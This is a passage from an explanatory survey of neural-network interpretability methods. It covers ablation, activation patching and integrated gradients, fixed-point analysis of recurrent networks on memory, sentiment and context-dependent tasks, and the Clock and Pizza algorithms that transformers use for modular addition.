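Most individual weights in such a model remain hard to describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then removed the weight and tested the rule on new text. The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. By their strictest measure,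 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the model by Gao and colleagues passed. The rate was 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in its ordinary counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a standard small language model.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and explaining one doesn't directly explain any model already in use. Gao and colleagues tried to address the second problem by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to produce the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they describe the results as preliminary.

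### Removing a component

The most direct way to find which parts of a network matter is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and seeing what changes. Network A from earlier, which detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on, outputs the value of its first hidden unit minus twice that of its second. If we set the second unit to zero, the output changes only when both inputs are on, going from 0 to 2. This correctly suggests that the second unit handles that case.

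Many researchers set a component to its average instead of zero, because zero can be an unusual value for a component that is normally active. But the average can be just as unusual. The second unit in network A is 0 on three of the four inputs and 1 on the other, so its average is 0.25, a value it never takes on the task. Fixing it at 0.25 lowers the output by 0.5 on the three inputs where it was contributing nothing. The unit then seems to matter on all four inputs, but its apparent effect on those three comes only from the unnatural activation.

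Ablation can also miss components that matter, because other components can do the same job. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a number from one position to another. During training they randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers, so that each layer learned to do the copying alone. Removing either layer then does little harm, so a researcher who removed them one at a time could conclude that neither mattered.

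Backups are a problem for parameter decomposition too. One copy of a mechanism is enough to reproduce the output, so the method tends to leave out the other. It missed many of the attention pieces in this network. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest removing a component from the full network and, separately, from the isolated circuit. If removing it harms the circuit but hardly affects the full network, something outside the circuit is probably compensating. They found signs of this in their CSS decomposition.

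It also helps to run ablations in both directions, as Gao and colleagues did. They replaced everything outside a circuit with averages, and the model could still do the task, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. They then removed only the circuit and performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary. A circuit with a full backup would pass the first test and fail the second.

### Swapping activations between inputs

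An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Researchers usually choose two inputs that differ in one respect. If the swap moves the output towards the answer for the other input, the component carries information about that difference. Researchers also use interchange interventions to test a complete algorithm, but searching for components requires only a suitable pair of inputs.

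The choice of input pair limits what swapping values between the two inputs can reveal. In the quotation-mark task, an obvious pair is the same text opened with a single mark and with a double mark. Swapping the value that encodes the type of mark should change the prediction. Swapping the value that locates the opening mark may have little effect, because it is positive in both cases, but ablating it would show that the circuit can't work without it.

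Swapping avoids made-up activations such as the 0.25 above, but it can still create combinations that never occur. The hidden units of network A have activations (2, 1) on the input (1, 1), and (1, 0) on the input (1, 0). If we run the network on (1, 1) but take the second unit's activation from (1, 0), the hidden activations become (2, 0) and the output is 2, which is wrong for both inputs. Swapping both units gives the expected output of 1. Testing one component at a time can therefore produce large, odd effects when the components can only be understood together.

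### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablation and swapping need at least one new run for every component, which is slow when there are millions of them. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the effects together. Backpropagation gives the slope of the output *y* with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. For a component with activation *a*, the estimated effect of setting it to zero is then:

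effect ≈ *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

This estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation, but it can be badly wrong if the output levels off. Take *y* = 1/(1 + e^−*a*), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At *a* = 10 the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.00005, so the estimated effect (slope times activation) is 0.0005. Setting *a* to zero in fact lowers the output to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the same error occurs in attention heads that already give nearly all their attention to one position. They stopped using gradient estimates in the 2025 version of parameter decomposition partly because the estimates were unreliable.

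Integrated gradients deal with this problem by averaging the slope over the path from zero to the actual value. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 10 is about 0.05, and multiplying by 10 gives the correct effect of 0.5. This requires computing the slope at many points along the path. The result still describes only one path, so researchers need to check it by removing components or building a reduced network.

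### Reducing a model of the retina

Tanaka and colleagues used integrated gradients to reduce their model of the salamander retina. The model is a three-layer convolutional network that predicts the firing of ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain. Its first layer has eight channels, each applying its own filter at every point on a 36 × 36 grid. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* that eight was the smallest number of channels that gave nearly the best predictions.

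The network was trained only on natural scenes, yet it also reproduced the retina's surprising response to artificial flashes. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time they would have responded to the next flash. If the flashes are further apart, the burst comes later, so the retina must somehow retain information about the interval.

To find out how the network does this, Tanaka and colleagues divided its response *r* among the first-layer units:

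*r* = Σ *A*_cxy, with *A*_cxy = (*W*_c ∗ *s*)_xy × ∫₀¹ (∂*r*/∂*z*_cxy)|_αs d*α*

Here *s* is the recent stimulus, *c* is the channel, and *x* and *y* give the position on the grid. *W*_c ∗ *s* is the output of the channel's filter, and *z*_cxy is the same quantity with the unit's bias added, before the rectifier. *α* scales the stimulus from blank (0) to full contrast (1), so the integral is the average slope along that path and acts as an effective weight from the unit to the ganglion cell. Since a blank stimulus produces no response, the attributions *A* add up exactly to *r*.

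The reduction then took three steps:

1. The formula gave 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 attributions, one for each first-layer unit.
2. A flash that fills the whole visual field looks the same at every position, so every unit in a channel has the same filter output. The researchers could therefore add up the effective weights within each channel, which left eight attributions.
3. They kept the smallest set of channels that could produce the burst and its changing delay. This left three pathways: one OFF pathway, which responds to dimming, and two ON pathways, which respond to brightening.

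The OFF pathway accounts for the small responses during the flashes, and the two ON pathways produce the burst. One ON pathway has a filter that peaks early but has a long tail, so it adds up the effects of several flashes and contributes most when they come quickly. The other has a filter that peaks later and fades fast, so it responds only to the last flash, whatever the interval. The early pathway makes the burst come earlier after rapid flashes than after slow ones, when it contributes little.

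The three-pathway explanation was a new hypothesis about the retina. An earlier theory relied on oscillations in the bipolar cells, which carry signals towards the ganglion cells, but recordings had not found these oscillations. Another theory used one ON and one OFF pathway and could account for a shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak. However, the three pathways are not a fully independent model, because their effective weights change with the stimulus and have to be calculated from the full network.

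The retina may not work the way the network does. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the network's internal units closely matched recordings from real cells that were not used in its training, but they do not think that each layer corresponds directly to one type of cell.

In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) later tested the timing of the burst in the mouse retina. They used a drug to block the inhibitory signals that some amacrine cells, another type of retinal cell, send with the chemical glycine. In the 12 cells they analysed, the burst remained but its delay no longer tracked the time between flashes. Each extra millisecond between flashes delayed the burst by an average of 1.13 milliseconds before the drug and 0.07 milliseconds after it.

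Ebert and colleagues argue that two excitatory ON pathways with different timing cannot explain this result. They propose instead that an inhibitory connection delays the burst and weakens when flashes come quickly. Their model correctly predicted that the delay would follow the interval less closely after five flashes than after twelve. They suggest that the pathways found in the network mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. Mice and salamanders may also differ. If the finding does hold in salamanders, the three pathways could still explain the network well, but the network would produce the right timing by a different mechanism from the retina's.

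## Recurrent networks: explaining a solution by its dynamics

A list of important units often explains little about a recurrent network, because the units keep affecting one another from step to step. Researchers have had more success describing where the hidden state as a whole settles, where it slows down, and how inputs push it from one place to another. They use tools from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time under a fixed rule.

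### A memory made of one unit

A network with a single unit is enough to show the main ideas. Its hidden state *h* is one number, which changes as follows:

*h*ₜ = tanh(2*h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ)

When the input *x* is zero, the network has fixed points at *h* = −0.957, 0 and 0.957, where *h* stays the same from one step to the next. The outer two are stable, because a state close to one of them moves closer. The middle one is unstable, because a state slightly above 0 rises to 0.957 and a state slightly below 0 falls to −0.957. The unit can therefore store one bit.

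Suppose the state is −0.957 and an input of 1 arrives. After one step the state is −0.72, and if the input stops there, the state falls back to −0.957. If the input lasts for three steps, the state reaches 0.16 and continues to climb to 0.957 after the input ends. An input changes the stored bit only if it pushes the state past the unstable point at 0, so an explanation of the memory has to include that point.

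### Finding the points in a large network

In a network with hundreds of units, fixed points are too hard to find by hand. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that is now the standard method. They wrote it for networks that change continuously, but it works in the same way for networks that change in steps. If *F*(*h*, *x*) is the hidden state that follows *h* when the input is *x*, the procedure is:

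1. Hold the input constant, usually at zero.
2. Run the network on its task and save a sample of its hidden states as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust *h* (leaving the weights alone) to make *q*(*h*) = ½‖*F*(*h*, *x*) − *h*‖² as small as possible. This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step.
4. Keep the fixed points, where *q* is zero to within numerical precision, and the slow points, where *q* is small but not zero.
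5. At each point, compute the Jacobian *J*, a table of how much each unit's next activation changes when each unit's current activation changes slightly.
6. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of *J*, and compare them with the paths that the hidden state takes during the task.

Minimising *q* finds stable points, points that are unstable in every direction, and saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable points, and running it backwards would find only the points that are unstable in every direction.

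Slow points matter because a trained network can usually do its task without a perfect memory. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The state drifted along this sheet, but slowly enough that the slow points were effectively fixed during a normal trial of about 30 seconds. To trace the drift, the researchers simulated 1,000 seconds.

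### What the eigenvalues say about memory

Close to a fixed point, we can treat the network as linear. If *d* is a small displacement from the point, then

*d*ₜ ≈ *J* *d*ₜ₋₁

An eigenvector of *J* is a direction in which *J* only stretches or shrinks a displacement, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. After *t* steps, the displacement is λᵗ times its original size, so it shrinks if λ is between −1 and 1 and grows if λ is outside that range. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the state rotates around the point as the displacement shrinks or grows.

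For directions that fade, setting |λ|ᵗ equal to e^(−*t*/τ) gives a time constant, τ = −1/ln|λ|, which is the number of steps a displacement takes to fall to 37% of its original size. The last column of the table shows how much of the displacement remains after 175 steps, about the number of words in an average Yelp review.

| λ | Time constant, in steps | Remaining after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
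| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.000001% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |
| 1 | Never fades | 100% |

A small difference in λ therefore has a very large effect on memory. A network needs at least one eigenvalue very close to 1 to retain information from the start of a review.

The Hartman-Grobman theorem justifies studying *J* instead of the full network. As Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) explain in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. The approximation then correctly shows which directions lead towards the point and which lead away. The theorem does not guarantee that the approximation is numerically accurate or specify how far from the point the resemblance extends.

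The exception matters because a perfect memory requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1. For example, the rules *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ − *h*ₜ₋₁³ and *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *h*ₜ₋₁³ both have a fixed point at 0. A small displacement from it slowly shrinks under the first rule and slowly grows under the second. But both rules have an eigenvalue of 1 there, so their linear approximations are identical and predict that the displacement stays the same. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) notes that this gap in the theory has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. Still, when an explanation relies on eigenvalues near 1, researchers need to check it by running the full network.

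### Three bits and eight stable points

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. It has three inputs, each paired with an output. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and its output has to show the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Three bits have eight combinations, so the network needs eight states that it can hold indefinitely.

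The search started from 600 hidden states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddle points with one unstable direction. The remaining two had four unstable directions each and served no obvious purpose.

To test whether the network uses the saddles to switch between memories, the researchers chose one switch and gradually increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory, until the pulse was large enough to move the state to the new one. The saddle therefore has the same role as the unstable point at 0 in the one-unit memory.

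However, the trained network is more than three copies of the one-unit memory. Three independent copies would have 27 fixed points: eight stable, twelve with one unstable direction, six with two and one with three. The trained network has 16 points with one unstable direction, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. These extra saddles arose in training, and we could not have inferred them from the task.

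The linear approximation can also work far from a fixed point, where the theorem does not guarantee that it will. In another example, a 200-unit network received a constant input specifying one of 51 frequencies and had to output a sine wave at that frequency. For each input, the hidden state traced a loop around a fixed point. The state never came close to this point, but the speed of rotation predicted by the eigenvalues there matched the frequency of the wave very well.

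### Sentiment classification along a line

These tasks were deliberately simple. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a practical problem, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of text: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra components that control what it stores, trained on Yelp.

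The activations of individual units looked indecipherable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews. Words like "amazing" moved the state one way, words like "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. This suggested a line attractor, a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states. A state can stay anywhere along the line, so its position could serve as a running score.

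The researchers derived four predictions from this idea and tested each one:

- The fixed points should form a line that points in the direction used by the output. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, and they did lie along such a curve.
- Without input, the state should quickly reach the line and then stay put. It slowed almost to a stop within a few steps from every starting state they tried. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100, while the rest faded faster.
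- Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions. They did so at all the fixed points.
- The network should store these pushes as movement along the line. The slowest eigenvector at each fixed point did point along it.

The mathematics of the last two predictions also explains how one network can respond to many words but remember only their sentiment. Each eigenvector *r* has a partner ℓ, known as the left eigenvector, which measures how much any given push contributes to movement along *r*. If a word *x* occurs *k* steps before the end of the review, its contribution to the final state along *r* is approximately

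λᵏ (ℓ · *J*_inp *x*) *r*

Here *J*_inp *x* is the word's immediate effect on the network's state. The term in brackets is close to zero for neutral words and has opposite signs for positive and negative ones. Since λ is nearly 1, the word's position in the review matters little. In effect, the network subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones.

If this were the whole explanation, the network would be no more accurate than a bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores their order. We can check this against the accuracies below.

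| | Bag of words | LSTM | Best recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Stanford sentences | 79.7% | 80.1% | 80.3% |

On IMDB and the Stanford sentences, the recurrent networks do little or no better than the bag-of-words model. On Yelp, the best recurrent network makes over a third fewer errors than the bag-of-words model, so it must be doing something besides counting. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect an additional mechanism for phrases like "not bad", but they did not identify one in this study.

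The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicts the next hidden state with an error of about 10%. If the approximation runs by itself for a whole review, the errors build up and its accuracy is much worse than the LSTM's. A linear model trained directly on the task is only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear systems can do the task, and the larger loss comes from approximating this particular network. The line attractor is a good explanation of how the LSTM keeps a running score, but the set of linear approximations cannot replace the network.

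### Choosing between motion and colour

The sentiment networks always use their inputs in the same way, but Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a task in which the same input matters only some of the time. Two macaque monkeys watched moving red and green dots, then looked at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, part of the prefrontal cortex. They combined the responses of 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons, mostly recorded in separate sessions.

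Recordings from both monkeys showed that motion signals reached this area even when they were irrelevant, although many neuroscientists had expected the brain to filter them out earlier. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore changed the neural activity more than moderate motion that it was supposed to report, yet only the moderate motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. The directions in activity space that represented motion and choice also stayed much the same in both contexts, which ruled out two other theories. The results for colour were similar in one monkey and unclear in the other.

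To find a mechanism that would fit the recordings, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. At every step, the network received noisy motion and colour signals, plus two inputs indicating which signal to use. Its activity resembled the recordings, and a fixed-point analysis revealed a line attractor in each context. Position along the line represented the accumulated evidence for one choice over the other.

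The network selected the right signal by changing ℓ, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. A simplified network with two coordinates, one for choice and one for motion, shows how this works. The motion coordinate halves at every step. The lost half moves to the choice coordinate when motion is relevant and disappears when colour is relevant. The table follows a single pulse of motion, giving the choice coordinate first.

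| Step | Motion relevant | Colour relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0, 0.125 |
| Eventually | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both contexts, the input is the same and the line attractor runs along the choice coordinate. The selection vector is (1, 1) when motion is relevant and (1, 0) when it is not. The distance the state eventually moves along the line is the dot product of this vector with the pulse (0, 1), which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The state also moves away from the choice axis and then returns, tracing the kind of arc seen in the monkeys' recordings.

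This account predicts that a brief pulse of irrelevant evidence will clearly change the network's activity at first but have no lasting effect. It also predicts that the selection vector will be nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant input. Smith and colleagues confirmed the second prediction in their own 128-unit networks, where the top eigenvalue was 1 in both contexts.

The explanation is more certain for the network than for the monkeys. *A new theoretical framework jointly explains behavioral and neural variability across subjects* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues) shows that the lasting effect of an input pulse *i* depends on the product *s* · *i*, where *s* is the selection vector. Context could change this product by changing *s*, as in the trained network, or by changing *i* before it reaches the recurrent circuit. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations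 of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted both types of model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex. A model with context-dependent recurrent dynamics and one with subtle changes to the inputs performed equally well. The large input changes that an early filter would make don't fit the data, but small ones may be enough to explain it.

### Training a linear description alongside the network

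Standard fixed-point analysis does not tell researchers which of the many fixed points to use for a given hidden state. Usually they take the nearest one, and the resulting errors can build up, as they did for the sentiment classifier. Smith and colleagues dealt with both problems by training the explanation together with the network. Their method has three parts:

- an ordinary recurrent network;
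- a small second network that takes the current state and proposes a nearby point at which to linearise;
- a switching linear system, which uses the recurrent network's own Jacobians at the proposed points to move from step to step.

Training rewards the recurrent network and the linear system for doing the task, and penalises proposed points that are not nearly fixed and any difference between the two systems' states. After training, the linear system can run a whole trial by itself. On both the three-bit and motion-and-colour tasks, it followed its network more closely than the standard method did, even though the standard method restarted from the network's true state at every step.

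However, joint training can change the solution that researchers want to explain. On the three-bit task, ordinary training produced stable points with saddles between them. Joint training produced eight points with several eigenvalues close to 1, and the saddles disappeared. The same thing happened when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network. On the motion-and-colour task, the solution hardly changed. Joint training is therefore a good way to obtain a network that researchers can explain, but if they use it to explain an existing network, they have to check that it preserves the solution.

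If joint training fails to produce a good switching linear description, the task may require dynamics that linear approximations around fixed points do not capture.

### Reducing the network to a few equations

Another approach restricts the recurrent weights so that the network has only a few independent variables. In the simplest case, the recurrent weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, *W*_rec = *m* *n*ᵀ, and has rank one. The hidden state then affects the next step only through the single number κₜ = *n* · *h*ₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the equation for a recurrent network gives

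κₜ₊₁ = *n* · tanh(*m* κₜ + *W*_in *x*ₜ + *b*)

This equation is exact and has only one variable, however many units the network has. For example, if a network has 1,000 units with no input or bias, every entry of *m* is 1 and every entry of *n* is 0.002, the equation becomes κₜ₊₁ = 2 tanh(κₜ). This is the one-unit memory again, with κ equal to 2*h*, so the network's million recurrent weights have the same effect as a single weight.

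More complicated tasks need a higher rank and so more variables. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* uses networks of rank three for a task like the monkeys', in which the relevant signal is either the location or the frequency of a stimulus. The researchers reduced each network to equations for its few internal variables, then linearised these around the line attractor. This gave a formula for how strongly each input affects the choice, broken down by the pathways between the variables. With the formula, they could define a change in the selection vector in terms of particular pathways, which a list of eigenvectors does not show directly.

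Most trained networks do not have low-rank weights, so researchers have to either impose low rank during training or fit a low-rank network to the activity of an ordinary one. In the second case, the equations describe the fitted network exactly but are only a hypothesis about the original.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the restriction by allowing for curvature. It extends the slowest eigenvectors at a fixed point into a curved surface that the state never leaves once there. It writes all the other coordinates as polynomials in the few slow ones. Substituting these polynomials into the network's equations leaves a short set of equations for movement on the surface. Researchers must choose how many slow directions to keep and where to cut off the polynomials, because beyond some point extra terms no longer improve the approximation.

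This kind of reduction describes the motion-and-colour network with a single equation and changes the interpretation of its line attractor. When the motion and colour signals are off, the supposed line of fixed points is a curve along which the state moves slowly towards one stable point. When a clear signal is on, the curve has two stable points, one for each choice, with an unstable point between them, and the state moves towards the stable point for the correct choice. The line attractor remains a useful approximation over a trial, but the network does not store arbitrary amounts of evidence indefinitely.

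### When fixed points are not enough

Eigenvalues describe what happens to a displacement in the end, but a network may use what happens on the way. Take this two-unit linear system:

*J* = [0.5, 5; 0, 0.5]

Consider a linear network of two units in which each unit keeps half its activation at every step and the second unit also drives the first with a weight of 5. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so activity eventually fades, but the large connection between the units amplifies it first. A pulse of 1 to the second unit produces activations of 5, 5, 3.75 and 2.5 in the first unit over the next four steps. One of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' two models of the prefrontal cortex relies on transient amplification of this general kind. If a network gives its answer during the transient, a list of fixed points and time constants can miss the essential step.

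Changing inputs cause a different problem, because the fixed points depend on the input. With a constant input of 1, the one-unit memory has only one fixed point, at 0.995. The other stable point and the boundary between them have disappeared, so an input that lasts long enough always switches the bit to positive. In language tasks the input changes with every word, so the state may never have time to approach any of the fixed points the search finds.

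Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues encountered this in networks that classify requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They searched for fixed points with the input set to zero, starting from over 25,000 hidden states. They found three to five stable points, depending on the network's design, and various saddles. With at most five stable points, the networks cannot give each of the seven request types its own, so they do not store their answers the way the three-bit memory does.

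The paths of the hidden states were more informative. Each request moved the state away from the starting point, and requests of the same type ended close together. Each cluster lay in nearly the same direction as the output weights for its type, which explains how the network could classify requests correctly without the state having to settle.

Earlier work on text classification had suggested that seven categories would require six dimensions. In one set of networks, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues needed only four or five to capture 95% of the variation in the hidden states. Even this count may overstate the number of variables, because it measures how much space the activity occupies, as Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) point out in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. For example, a twisted ring can extend into three or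 more dimensions even though one number, the angle, specifies each position on it.

The same approach helped explain errors on a second set of requests, about air travel, in which nearly three quarters of the examples were of one type. A network with 64 hidden units classified 93.7% of the test requests correctly but misclassified every request about meals, a type with only six training examples. The common types formed separate clusters, while most of the rare ones were mixed together in one region, where the output weights could not reliably separate them.

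## Modular addition: recovering an algorithm from the weights

Researchers have explained how a trained network does one small task, modular addition, by recovering an explicit algorithm and checking it against the network's weights. The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *p* − 1, and outputs the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. Hours on a clock work this way with *p* = 12, since four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

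In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with *p* = 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 feedforward neurons. It reads three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of *a* and *b* and tested it on the rest.

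They chose this task because networks learn it in a strange way. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Grokking* that small networks sometimes go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after memorising the training examples, a delayed jump known as grokking. The network with *p* = 113 memorised its training examples in about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on new examples until about the 10,000th pass.

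### Finding waves in the weights

The first clue was that a neuron's activation repeats at regular intervals as either input increases. Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, found this early in the project. The attention weights and output scores are also periodic.

The Fourier transform, the standard tool for studying periodic patterns, rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. The network stores a vector of 128 entries for each of the 113 input numbers, so each entry gives a list of 113 values. Such a list can contain waves of 56 frequencies, where frequency *k* means *k* full cycles over the 113 numbers. Only six frequencies had more than negligible strength in the trained network's vectors, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

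Nanda and colleagues then multiplied the network's last two weight matrices together, which gives a table of how strongly each neuron affects each answer's score. The same five frequencies appeared in this table. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced the table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size.

### Turning addition into rotation

A pair of waves with frequency *k* represents the number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/*p*, or equivalently as a point on a circle. Adding two numbers modulo *p* is then the same as adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the algorithm has four steps:

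1. Represent *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* by cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For every possible answer *c*, compute
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
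4. Add up these scores over the key frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The third step is easy for a network because the values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) never change. The output weights can store them, and the rest is a weighted sum. The second step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. An attention head can do this, since it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. Nanda and colleagues concluded that two of the four heads did so, each at one frequency, while the other two made the input waves stronger. Feedforward neurons can also multiply, because a nonlinear function of a sum usually contains products of the terms being added. For example, (*x* + *y*)² contains 2*xy*.

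For example, when *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the sum is 9 and the right answer is 9 mod 7 = 2.

| Answer *c* | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.38. A second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With *p* = 113, the lead from a single frequency is much smaller. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the right answer.

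### Checking the algorithm against the network

If this is what the network does, cosines of the predicted form should account for its scores. A fit with one coefficient per frequency explained 95% of the variation in the scores for all 113 answers to all 12,769 questions. The activations along the ten directions that the output weights read from should also follow cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction.

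The researchers also changed the network and measured the loss. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten wave directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
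| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Four networks trained from other seeds gave similar results, although they used different sets of three or four key frequencies.

The improvements in the table suggest that what the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise. They also mean the algorithm is a cleaned-up version of the network rather than an exact copy. The remaining 79 neurons did not fit a one-frequency formula well.

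### The sudden jump in accuracy

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it at earlier points in training. They used two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing. The two measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** The excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss, so the network is learning the training examples without the key frequencies.
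- **Circuit formation, up to pass 9,400.** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. The network increasingly relies on the waves, even though its ordinary training and test losses hardly change.
- **Cleanup, up to pass 14,000.** The test loss suddenly drops as the network loses what is left of its memorised answers.

The jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a long, gradual change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The wave algorithm can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorisation can. Their networks never made the jump without weight decay or a similar penalty.

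These measures could not have predicted when the jump would happen, and computing them required knowing the finished network's key frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures by first analysing the completed mechanism. It also describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. The theory correctly predicted two new effects: "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise, and "semi-grokking", in which the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy.

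In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks. They attribute the delay to a difference in how the training and test losses depend on the overall size of the weights.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and asked whether every network that learns the task uses it. They trained transformers with *p* = 59. In some of these, they fixed the attention weights so that the heads could not multiply anything. These networks still learned the task, and Zhong and colleagues found that one of them used a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm:

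1. Place *a* and *b* on a circle, as in the Clock algorithm.
2. Find the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. Work out which line the midpoint is on.

Midpoints for the same sum can lie on either side of the centre, so the third step uses absolute values. Two rectifiers are enough to compute one, as in network B from earlier. The resulting score for answer *c* is approximately

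|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

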